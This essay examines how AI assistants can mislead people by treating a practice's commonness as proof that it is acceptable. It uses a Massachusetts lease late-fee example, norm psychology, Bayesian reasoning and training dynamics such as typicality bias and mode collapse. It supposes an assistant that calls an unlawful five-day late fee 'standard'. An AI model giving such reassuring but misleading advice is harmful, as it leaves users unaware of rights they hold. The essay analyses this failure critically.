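# When AI advisers treat what is common as acceptable

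## What "common" and "acceptable" mean when someone asks for advice

People bring everyday decisions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they often ask, "Is this normal?" "Normal" can mean that something happens often or that it is all right. The first sense is prevalence, which is how often a practice, term or choice occurs in a stated population. A prevalence inference is the conclusion that something is acceptable, fair or advisable because it is common. Assistants now give enough advice for the difference to matter. In July, O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *AI as a secret confidant* on a Pew Research Center survey of Americans, in which 49% said they used chatbots. Of all adults, 10% said they used them for emotional support or advice, as did 20% of people under 30.

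Suppose a tenant in Massachusetts is about to sign a lease with a clause that charges $50 if the rent is five days late. The tenant pastes the clause into an assistant and asks whether it is normal, and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's standard." The tenant may have wanted to know how often landlords write such clauses, whether this one is lawful, whether it is fair, or whether to sign the lease or object. The reply could be taken as an answer to any of these questions, but it answers only the first.

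### Four questions and the evidence for each

Furth-Matzkin, in *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable and Misleading Clauses in Consumer Contracts*, compared the terms of 70 residential leases from Massachusetts with the state's landlord and tenant law. Of the 70 leases, 27 had a late-fee clause, and 11 of those 27 charged the fee before the rent was thirty days late. A fee that starts after five days would fall in that group of 11, so it appeared in at most 41% of the leases with a late fee and at most 16% of all the leases. Calling such a fee "standard" would therefore be wrong for this sample, even if the word meant only "common".

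The sample is small, and the published version of the study, *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, places it in the Greater Boston area, so the statewide share could well be different. The count also covers only when the fee falls due, not how common a $50 fee is. Still, the gap between 41% and 16% shows why anyone who calls a clause common should say which leases they mean. Landlord and tenant law varies by state, and a clause that is unusual in Boston may be common elsewhere. If an assistant calls the clause "standard" without naming a place or a type of lease, nobody can check the claim.

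Whether the clause is lawful depends on the statute, however many leases include it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 15B* bars any interest or penalty for unpaid rent until thirty days after the rent was due. A count of leases is weak evidence of whether a term is valid. A common term would probably be valid if landlords left out terms that a court will not apply, but 11 of the 27 landlords who charged late fees in Furth-Matzkin's sample included such a term.

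Fairness is harder to judge, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on every fact. Relevant evidence would include the size of the fee relative to the rent, what a late payment costs the landlord, and what tenants and landlords consider reasonable. Nolo's *Overview of Landlord-Tenant Laws in Massachusetts*, a guide from a legal publisher, gives the rule of thumb that a late fee is generally reasonable if it stays within 4% to 5% of the rent and has an upper limit. A $50 fee on a $2,000 rent is 2.5%. The tenant might therefore find the amount modest, but the landlord would still have no right to it on day five.

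Nor does the statute settle what is fair. A bill before the Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to the modification of late fees* (2019), would have cut the thirty days to ten. Somebody who supports that change presumably thinks the present rule asks too much of landlords, and somebody who opposes it thinks tenants need the time. Neither of them is mistaken about what the law is. (The five-day fee would have been too early under the bill as well.)

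Whether to sign or object still depends on how likely the tenant is to pay late, how many other apartments are available, and whether the landlord would strike out the clause or pick another applicant. The law also matters, because it can limit when the landlord may collect a fee. MassLegalHelp's *Rent*, a legal-aid guide, says that tenants owe a late fee only if a written lease provides for one, and that even then the landlord cannot collect it in the first thirty days. One tenant could sensibly sign and refuse to pay any fee demanded too early, while another might prefer to have the clause removed now and avoid the argument. It can also make sense to accept an unfair term for the sake of a good apartment, or to turn down a lease in which every term is fair.

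Suppose Furth-Matzkin had found the five-day fee in 60 of the 70 leases. "That's standard" would then be true, and the tenant would know a little more about the local market and perhaps about the odds of finding a lease without the clause, which bears on the decision. But the clause wouldn't be any more lawful or fair.

A tenant who gets this wrong may have no other way to find out. Furth-Matzkin also surveyed 300 Massachusetts tenants and found that they relied mainly, and sometimes solely, on the lease to learn their rights, and rarely sought legal advice. A tenant who asks an assistant has already gone further than most of them did, and could easily stop there if the answer is reassuring.

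### What people do and what people approve of

Social psychologists have worked with a version of this distinction for decades. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, complained that both ordinary speakers and academics used the word "norm" for two different things. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. A descriptive norm influences behaviour because it is evidence about what is likely to work. Cialdini and colleagues summarise the reasoning as "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." An injunctive norm influences behaviour because people expect approval or blame from others.

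They also explained that the two norms are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of. But the norms can differ. People widely disapprove of littering, yet in one of their experiments, visitors to a parking garage littered far more when the floor was already covered in litter.

The two terms help with the lease but do not replace the four questions. The descriptive norm answers the question about frequency. In the Boston sample, most landlords had no late-fee clause. The injunctive norm bears on fairness, but landlords and tenants may well approve of different things, so one has to ask whose approval is meant. A group can also approve of a practice that treats some people badly, so its approval is evidence about fairness but not proof. Lawfulness and the tenant's decision are separate from both norms.

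Descriptive norms are also much easier to learn by watching. Nathan Lloyd and Peter Lewis make this point in a short paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *ToM4AI 2025* (2025), a collection from a workshop on AI and the understanding of other minds. They draw on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who separates expectations about what others will do from beliefs about what others think one ought to do. People can form the first kind by observation, but they can't see the second kind directly, so they work it out from punishments, are told, or assume that a rule must exist because the behaviour is so regular. This last step is close to a prevalence inference, except that people conclude that a rule exists rather than that the behaviour is acceptable.

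A language model has more to go on than a silent observer because it learns from text. That text includes leases, but also statutes, court decisions, advice columns and tenants' complaints about their landlords, and much of it concerns what people approve of and what the law allows. So the model may have the relevant information, but the user's question may not make clear which information to use.

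*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presented six language models with scenes in which somebody witnesses a crime. It used separate prompts to ask whether reporting the crime is right (an injunctive norm), whether people do report it (a descriptive norm), and whether the model itself would. For every model, the typical answer on rightness was overwhelmingly in favour of reporting, while predictions of how people act showed considerably less reporting and varied more with the circumstances. The models gave different answers because each prompt specified which question was meant, whereas "Is this normal?" could be a question about what is right or about what is common.

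### Three errors behind the same reply

When "that's standard" is bad advice, it can be bad for three quite different reasons, and the reply alone does not reveal which.

The assistant may be wrong about how common a practice is. If the Boston leases are a fair guide, the assistant in the tenant example made this mistake when it called a minority practice standard. This is an ordinary factual error that better data would correct.

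The assistant may instead know how common a practice is but wrongly treat that as evidence that the practice is acceptable. In Furth-Matzkin's sample, 21 leases required the tenant to pay the last month's rent in advance, and 18 of those (86%) did not mention that the landlord owes interest on the money. An assistant would be right to tell a tenant that most leases don't mention interest, but wrong to add that the tenant therefore has nothing to ask for, because the landlord owes the interest whether or not the lease mentions it. Only this error is a prevalence inference in the strict sense. Better data on leases will not correct it and may even make it worse, since an exact percentage makes the bad conclusion sound better supported.

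In the remaining case, the assistant gets the frequency right and draws no conclusion from it, but the user does. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant, "Many leases include a late fee." That is a reasonable description of 27 leases in 70. But the tenant asked because they had a lease to sign, so the sentence sounds like permission. If a friend who knew housing law looked at the clause and said only that lots of leases have those, most people would assume the friend saw nothing wrong with it. The tenant makes the same assumption when the assistant mentions no problem, and ends up with a false belief even though the reply was true.

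How much the assistant is to blame for this depends on what one thinks it owes the person asking. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, says the model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to the goals behind them. For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with one bug in a program probably wants to hear about the others. By that standard, an assistant that tells the tenant only how common something is takes the question too literally.

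An assistant can also err the other way, by lecturing on what landlords owe their tenants when a researcher compiling figures on late fees just wants the count. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, which suggests that the assistant should tell the tenant about the thirty-day rule and let them decide whether to sign. These are Anthropic's aims, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always meet them.

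The errors can also occur together. An assistant might base its idea of "standard" on leases in other states, infer that the clause is fine, and phrase the answer so warmly that the tenant stops reading the lease. To learn what went wrong, someone has to check the claimed frequency against a count, ask the assistant separately whether the clause is acceptable, and find out how the tenant understood the answer.

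### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with a base model, which is a language model that has learned only to predict text. They train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to whatever word, or piece of a word, actually came next. A base model extends a document rather than advising anyone, so given the opening "A late fee after five days is", it would continue with something that plausibly follows those words in a lease, a landlord's guide or an online forum.

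Such a model most directly learns how often things appear in writing, which differs from how often they happen. People write at length about unusual disputes but rarely mention a rent payment that arrived on time. A template lease copied onto a thousand websites appears a thousand times, even if no landlord uses it.

Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. Part of this training uses demonstrations, which are examples of the kind of reply they want. A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog distinguishes demonstration data from the general documents used in the first phase of training. Preference training follows, and moves the model towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. TDWI (2026), an organisation that teaches data and AI skills, describes the process with an AI rater. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a separate model, in place of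 a human rater, judges which better follows a written set of principles. Many such judgments are used to train a "reward model" to score responses, and the scores guide further training of the assistant. For Claude, the written principles are those of its constitution, which Anthropic calls a crucial part of its training process.

A rater compares two replies to the tenant, one saying that the fee is standard and the other that the landlord cannot charge it for thirty days. If the rater knows Massachusetts law or looks it up, they will prefer the second. Otherwise, they may choose whichever reads better, and the training will reward that choice whether or not it is correct.

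## Why people infer acceptability from frequency, and when they are right

A rater who does not know the law on late fees may well prefer the reply that calls the fee standard, because "most leases have this" sounds like a reason to accept it. People reasoned this way long before AI assistants existed, and psychologists have measured how strongly the habit affects them. The habit matters for AI advice both when people rate the answers that shape a model and when they act on the answers it gives.

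### How far commonness sways people

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common generous and selfish acts were. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and can keep it or invest some of it for the group's benefit (*Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is*, a 2017 press release from Karolinska Institutet, the Swedish university that ran the study). After every round, participants judged the choices as right or wrong and said whether the players should lose money for them. They thought better of generous choices than of selfish ones, but they rated both kinds as more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made them. How common selfish choices were also affected whether participants would spend their own money to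 punish them.

Some of this tolerance may be sensible. A player who keeps the money takes advantage of the others when they all invest, but of hardly anyone when they keep theirs too. But that doesn't explain why generous choices were also judged more favorably when they were common. Someone who gives when nobody else does takes a bigger risk, so one might expect them to get more credit. Andreas Olsson, who led the research, blamed "flawed logic" that confuses facts with values. Judging this way may also appeal to people partly because it is quick. Participants judged common acts faster than rare ones, which Lindstrom and colleagues took as a sign that the judgment needed less mental work.

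People also seem to associate what is common with what is acceptable. *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms* (Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, 2015) found a strong association between "common" and "moral" using the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two ideas share a response key. In later experiments, people inferred approval from frequency and frequency from approval, and information about frequency influenced their own moral judgments. The study also found that people mixed up norms about what is common with norms about what is approved of when they tried to recall them. A tenant who hears that a clause is common could therefore later remember being told it was fine.

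*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, by Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, gives the most detailed numbers, from six studies with 2,671 participants. In the five main studies, people read short scenes about behaviour such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a co-worker's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. They rated each behaviour on 100-point scales, then answered trivia questions as a distraction. Next, they read the scenes again, were told that either 20% or 80% of the people present were behaving that way, and repeated their ratings.

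The table shows the average change, pooled over the five studies, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. The figures cover only behaviour that people tend to view negatively, because ratings of admirable behaviour started too near the top of the scale to rise much.

| What participants rated | After reading that 80% do it | After reading that 20% do it |
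|---|---|---|
| Whether other people approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Participants who learned that a behaviour was common came to think that others approved of it far more, but their own moral views barely changed on average. In the terms of the previous section, they mostly inferred an injunctive norm from a descriptive one, which is a smaller step than deciding that the behaviour is acceptable.

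The average of almost zero combines shifts in opposite directions. After reading that most people did something, participants raised their own moral ratings of unfair and unconventional behaviour, but lowered them for harmful behaviour and matters of taste. This suggests that personal morality is not immune on questions about leases and salaries, which are usually about fairness. The shifts were still modest. Participants who read that 80% of people did something and those who read that 20% did ended up 24 to 30 points apart on whether others approve, but only 1 to 6 points apart on their own moral view.

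Lindstrom's participants changed their own judgments more readily, it seems, and the likeliest reason is that they were judging moves in an unfamiliar game. Nearly everyone already has an opinion about stealing lunch. Deutchman and colleagues likewise suggest that descriptive norms have more influence where people are unsure what is appropriate. If so, a tenant reading a late-fee clause for the first time is more exposed than most of the people in these scenes were. (The participants came from an online work platform, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.)

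Surveys show the same association across many countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021), in *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, analysed answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries in the European Values Study. Respondents rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent than others did also tended to think it more justified, and each person tended to be more lenient about the behaviours they thought were frequent. The association was somewhat stronger among less religious people. The researchers had predicted this because they expected such people to rely less on religious authorities for their moral judgments and more on what others do.

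A survey of this kind can't show that perceived commonness caused the leniency. Somebody who cheats on their taxes, for example, has a motive to believe both that everyone does it and that it is harmless.

People also care whose behaviour it is. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) ran two studies with made-up behaviours and groups, and two with health behaviours among members of different racial groups. Participants said a behaviour was more moral when it was more common in their own group, while its frequency in another group had a significantly weaker effect. This fits an evolutionary explanation set out in *Why Do People (Not) Engage in Social Distancing?*, a paper on how people followed norms during the COVID-19 pandemic. Anyone who ended up on the minority side of a dispute risked ostracism, punishment or death, so it would have been safer to judge right and wrong by the behaviour of the people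 nearby. Such explanations are hard to test, and a motive to avoid being in the minority is no reason to think that the majority is correct.

### When frequency is good evidence

Inferring acceptability from frequency works rather well for everyday manners. A visitor who knew only what people usually do in libraries would seldom give offence there. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as laughing in a library or kissing in a job interview. Across the 150 combinations, the more common people thought a behaviour was, the more appropriate people rated it. The correlation was 0.84, which means that perceived commonness accounts for about 71% of the variation in the ratings (0.84 squared).

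Eriksson and colleagues point out that how common a behaviour is and how appropriate people judge it to be may influence each other. People may avoid laughing in libraries because it is inappropriate, so their behaviour is evidence of the rule. Or they may call it inappropriate because they seldom see it, so the correlation comes partly from their habit of inferring acceptability from frequency.

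Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what the inference depends on. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't. Even odds mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. For a practice that turns out to be common, the rule is:

odds that it is acceptable, given that it is common = prior odds that it is acceptable × P(common if acceptable) / P(common if unacceptable)

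The prior odds are the odds one gave that the practice was acceptable before learning that it was common. The fraction compares how often acceptable practices become common with how often unacceptable ones do, and its size determines how much learning that the practice is common should change those odds.

Suppose most roofers in a town wear the same model of work boot, and a newcomer to the trade initially thinks it as likely as not that the boot is good. Roofers buy their own boots, wear them every day and replace the ones that fail, so a good boot is more likely to become common among them than a bad one. If those chances are 60% and 10% (all the numbers here are invented), the boot is six times as likely to become common if it is good. Learning that it is common therefore raises the odds that it is good from even to 6 to 1, and the probability from 50% to about 86%. The newcomer has good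 reason to take the other roofers' choice into account.

When one side drafts a contract clause and nobody on the other side reads it, the clause's fairness doesn't affect how many customers the drafter gets. Fair and unfair clauses then have the same chance of becoming common, say 50%. The fraction is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so a reader who initially thought the clause 50% likely to be fair should still think so, however many contracts contain it. If unfair clauses make money for the drafter, they may spread more easily, with a 60% chance of becoming common against 40% for fair ones. The fraction is then 0.4/0.6, which is below 1, and learning that a clause is common should lower the reader's estimate that it is fair from 50% to 40%.

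So commonness is good evidence where people choose freely and find out how their choices turn out. It also matters who bears the harm. Suppose most roofers tip their old shingles into a ravine. They do it freely and know exactly how much it saves them, so the habit is good evidence that dumping is cheap for roofers, but no evidence that it is fair to the people who live downstream. Several of the acts in the psychological studies are like this. Keeping the money in a public goods game and cheating on taxes can both be common simply because they leave people with more money.

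The conclusion also depends on the newcomer's initial estimate. If the boot came from a maker with a poor record, the newcomer might give it only a one in ten chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, or 40%, so the boot would still probably be bad even though most roofers wear it. Direct evidence can also make the count unnecessary. For example, the Massachusetts statute settles whether the five-day late fee is lawful.

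People follow part of this reasoning. When Deutchman and colleagues told participants that a behaviour was common, those who already believed this changed their view of others' approval less, which makes sense because expected news carries little information. But the scenes varied only how many people did something, not why. The results therefore don't show whether people give less weight to how common a behaviour is when it became common for bad reasons, which is the adjustment that advice on contracts most needs.

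Large numbers can also mislead because they strengthen the evidence only when people decide separately. Suppose ten landlords each read a clause and decide whether to keep it, with a 60% chance of keeping it if it is fair and a 40% chance if it is not. One landlord keeping the clause is weak evidence that it is fair, because that is only 1.5 times as likely if the clause is fair. If all ten decide separately and keep it, that is about 58 times as likely if the clause is fair, which would raise a 50% probability that it is fair to about 98%.

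Suppose instead that one person decides to put the clause in a template, and a thousand landlords download it without reading it. Each of them would have used the clause whether or not it was fair, so their copies add no evidence that it is. The thousand leases together provide only as much evidence as the original decision, which raises the probability that the clause is fair from 50% to 60%. In practice, a few landlords will read the template and strike out what they dislike, so a thousand copies are slightly stronger evidence than one decision, but far weaker than a thousand independent ones.

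Frequency is also weaker evidence of acceptability when people copy each other's conduct. Lindstrom and colleagues ran computer simulations of populations whose members judged an act by how common it was. That rule alone produced moral norms that stayed stable and then changed suddenly. In such a population, a practice could be nearly universal even though hardly anyone had judged it on its merits.

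### When commonness helps to make a thing right

Bayes' rule treats commonness as evidence of a separate fact, such as whether a boot keeps the rain out. But sometimes there is no separate fact, and a choice is correct partly because most people make it. Neither side of the road is inherently better to drive on. If a share p of oncoming drivers keep right, a driver who keeps right will pass the next car safely with probability p, and one who keeps left will do so with probability 1 − p. Keeping right is therefore safer when p is more than a half, and keeping left is reckless where nearly everyone keeps right. In a country where everyone keeps left, keeping left is safer for the same reason.

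Queuing is similar but has more to do with fairness. Where people stand in line, someone who walks to the front takes a turn from others who waited because they expected to be served in order. In a crowded bar where the bartender keeps track of who came first, walking straight to the counter wrongs nobody. People should get their turn whatever the local custom, but the custom determines how they get it, and therefore which actions are rude.

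Practices like these are coordination conventions, meaning that several rules would work and people do best by following the same one as everybody else. One test is whether the practice would be just as good if most people did the opposite. Driving on a particular side of the road passes, since the other side would then work equally well. Suppose most leases in a city start on 1 September. A tenant who wants a wide choice of apartments has a good reason to move then because others do, and would have just as good a reason to move in June if June were the custom. By contrast, a tenant charged a late fee after five days gains nothing from the fact that other landlords charge it too.

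### Appropriateness as convention and sanction

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, apply this kind of explanation to social life in general, from greetings and dress to what a chatbot may joke about. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their practical concern is how AI systems can behave suitably in many settings.

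They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and they make this precise with a thought experiment about memory. Let m stand for everything a person remembers, and let m′ be the same memories with every "hello" replaced by "duck duck duck". The person is sensitive to convention if

P("hello" given m′) < P("hello" given m)

and if, with the altered memories, they would be more likely to greet people with "duck duck duck" than with "hello". The more of the memories one replaces, the stronger the effect should be.

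Leibo and colleagues count as a sanction anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, including gossip that never reaches its target. A behaviour is a norm among strangers when a whole society has a convention of approving of it, or of disapproving of the alternative. Appropriateness therefore depends on how common the approval or disapproval is, not on how common the behaviour is. Littering stays inappropriate even where most people do it, as long as they generally frown on it. An adviser who followed the theory would consider how people react to a late fee charged early, more than how many landlords charge one.

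The theory accounts for things that a list of universal principles would struggle to explain. A word with an innocuous literal meaning can be a slur solely because of how people use it and react to it, yet using it is no less serious for that. People have also fought over customs with no practical consequence. Leibo and colleagues mention religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. The theory also explains why a group can change a norm that one person alone can't. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments by Centola and colleagues in which a committed minority of around 25% was enough to get everyone else to adopt a new convention.

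There is also a political argument for following local norms. Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together without a deep shared objective, though much work on AI safety assumes that people have one, perhaps hidden, which a machine could discover and pursue. People who disagree about basic values can live together because they share ways of preventing and settling conflicts. One of the most important is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which gets people to take turns and return lost wallets without first agreeing on why they should. An assistant that applied a single standard everywhere would impose one group's values on the rest or be too bland to suit anybody. The argument seems right for many requests. Someone who asks what to wear to a funeral, or how to address a partner's grandparents, wants to know what the people there expect, and the assistant has no deeper objective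 to discover.

But conventions can be unjust. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness and moral goodness do not always coincide. Their starkest example is slavery, which involved conduct that people at the time considered appropriate. A milder example comes from Babcock and others (2017), who found that women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, are asked to do them and agree to do them more often than men. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether it is normal that she takes the notes at every meeting. Her colleagues expect it, thank her for it and would be annoyed if she refused, so by the theory it is appropriate. An assistant that judged only by their reactions could not tell her that it is also unfair.

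A defender of the theory could answer that nobody judges fairness from outside all conventions, and that the woman's complaint relies on another convention, that colleagues should share the chores. That may well be true, and critics of unjust customs have often appealed to principles their opponents already claimed to hold. But it doesn't help the assistant much, because the woman needs an adviser who will bring up that other convention, and a description of what her colleagues expect leaves it out.

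A lack of disapproval is also hard to interpret. Tenants do not complain about a clause they haven't read, and employees who dislike a clause may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. An observer who looked only for complaints would find none in either case and could conclude that everyone was content.

### Custom in court

Courts face the same problem when they decide whether someone took enough care, because the obvious comparison is with what others in the trade do. The best-known American ruling is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), from the federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them into shelter. Most tug companies did not supply receivers at the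 time.

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, agreed that reasonable care is usually the care people in a trade commonly take. But he held that custom never defines reasonable care, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, and that the courts ultimately decide what care requires. The court ruled against the tugs' owner.

This is close to what follows from Bayes' rule. Tug owners know their business and stand to lose from accidents, so their habits are some evidence of what is prudent. But a suitable receiver had become cheap and fairly reliable, and the court could weigh its cost directly against the danger to the barges. The custom was also probably out of date, since many owners would have chosen their equipment before radio was practical.

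American courts have traditionally given custom more weight in cases against doctors, partly because judges and juries struggle to evaluate medical decisions themselves. That too makes sense if custom is evidence. A juror can see that a cheap radio would have been worth having, but may have little besides the practice of other surgeons to use in judging a surgeon.

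## How training draws a model's answers towards the typical

A base model learns only from text, and its training rewards it for matching how often each continuation appears in that text. Preference training can then push the model further towards common answers, because raters tend to like what is familiar.

### Why predicting text rewards matching frequencies

Imagine a collection of leases in which the words "Rent is due on the" continue with "first" 90% of the time and "fifth" the other 10%. In training, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it gives "first" a probability of q and "fifth" the rest, its average penalty is

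−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

This is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.47 when q is 0.99, and at its minimum of 0.33 when q is 0.9. So this stage of training discourages a model from giving the common answer too high or too low a probability.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved a general result of this kind. They measure variety by collision probability, which is the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt coincide. The more repetitive the answers, the higher it is. Their theorem states that

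|model's collision probability − data's collision probability| ≤ √(excess penalty)

where the excess penalty is the gap between the model's average penalty and the lowest one possible. The model that gave "first" 99% has an excess of 0.144, so its collision probability can differ from that of the leases by at most 0.38. The actual difference is 0.16. As the excess shrinks to zero, so must the difference, which means that a base model that predicted its text almost perfectly would be about as varied as the text.

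### How much raters favour familiar text

Finished assistants are often much less varied than that. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model told the same joke about cars five times out of five. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse", after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the pull towards typical answers to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar, probable text when answers are equally good. They expected this bias because people tend to like things they have met before, and text that is easy to process strikes them as truer and better.

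Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They used two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to compute the probability of each reply's wording. They then estimated how well the difference in probability predicted which reply the raters found more helpful.

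The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A reply's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, or from roughly 41% to 59%, when it went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. Raters often chose the less typical reply, but their overall preference for the more typical one was far too large to be chance.

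Equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be both easier to predict and more useful, and this method would count the raters' preference for it as bias. In four other preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred reply was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Most of those datasets had no separate correctness scores for matching replies, and in one of them GPT-4 supplied the ratings instead of people. The evidence that raters prefer typical text is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much of that preference is a mistake.

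### How a slight preference becomes a lopsided one

A modest bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the finished model. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward that raters give an answer as

observed reward = true quality + α × log(base-model probability)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so makes no difference. Preference training looks for the model that earns the highest average reward after a penalty for departing from the base model. The strength of that penalty is β. The best solution to this problem is already known:

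new probability ∝ base probability × exp(observed reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one divides by the total at the end to make the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the first formula into the second turns the typicality term into an extra power of the base probability:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the base probability of each answer raised to the power γ, and γ is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

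Suppose the base model, advising the tenant with the five-day late fee, would call the fee standard 60% of the time and mention the thirty-day rule 40% of the time, and that raters who don't know the law consider the two replies equally good. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5. Then 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ is about 0.010. Dividing each by their sum shows that the trained model would call the fee standard 88% of the time and mention the rule 12% of the time. With a γ of 10, the split would be 98% to 2%.

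Typicality matters most when the replies are nearly equal in quality, because a small difference in quality can outweigh it. In this example, the two replies would tie if raters, ignoring familiarity, preferred the rarer one 55% of the time. A few raters who knew housing law could be enough. But the formula also assumes that raters can perceive true quality, and a legal error that no rater notices does not affect the reward.

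The α measured on HelpSteer can't be used directly in the formula, either. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, the sum over all its tokens. For a reply of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the sum. With β at 0.1, that makes γ about 1.06, which would turn a 60/40 split into 61/39. So the formula shows how typicality bias can sharpen a model's answers, but unless β were very small, the measured bias would explain little of the collapse in long replies, though it could explain more for answers of a word or two.

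Preference training can also narrow a model's answers when raters have no typicality bias and simply disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) analysed this case in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, that answer's probability after training is proportional to its base probability times p^(1/β). Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the 4:1 ratio from an 80/20 split is raised to the tenth power, so if the base model gave both answers equal probability, the majority's answer ends up with 99.9999% of the probability.

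This process favours the answer most raters prefer, which may not be the one the base model made most probable. An answer with a base probability of 40% would rise to 83% if 55% of raters preferred it and β was 0.1. A larger β keeps the probabilities closer to the base model's. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case called preference collapse, in which the base model favours one answer so heavily that the minority answer all but disappears. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 99% would stay at about 96% even if four in five raters preferred the alternative.

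Some sharpening towards the majority answer is useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters in one common dataset disagree 37% of the time, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error, which following the majority helps to remove. Their method lets developers set how varied the answers are separately from how closely the model stays to the base model. It worked best at a middle setting, where the model still gave the majority more than its proportional share.

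### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers, say five, with the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives the most typical distribution, which should resemble what the base model learned. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting.

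Direct prompts for the name of a US state kept producing a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

It's less clear that the improvement comes from the probabilities. An appendix to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 50 answers allowed, the plain request scored 90% on coverage with GPT-4o and verbalized sampling scored 84%, while the two were about equal with a small Llama model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports better results with a related approach. Twenty models first wrote stories with blanks for the characters' names, then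 proposed several sets of names with probabilities. This reduced repeated names by 89% on average. When the researchers instead banned overused names, such as Elara and Elias, the models began to overuse others.

A tenant who asked for five possible replies would be more likely to see the thirty-day rule among them. But the reply with the highest stated probability would not necessarily be the most accurate, because the method is meant to recover how often something appears in text.

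### Narrowing that starts before preference training

Typicality bias acts through preference training, but much of the narrowing can happen earlier, when a model learns from demonstrations. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They gave each copy prompts from 15 kinds of task, had it answer every prompt 16 times, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

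The "Think" version learned from demonstrations written by two reasoning models. The "Instruct" version started from Think's demonstration stage and then learned from a wider range of sources. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
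| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

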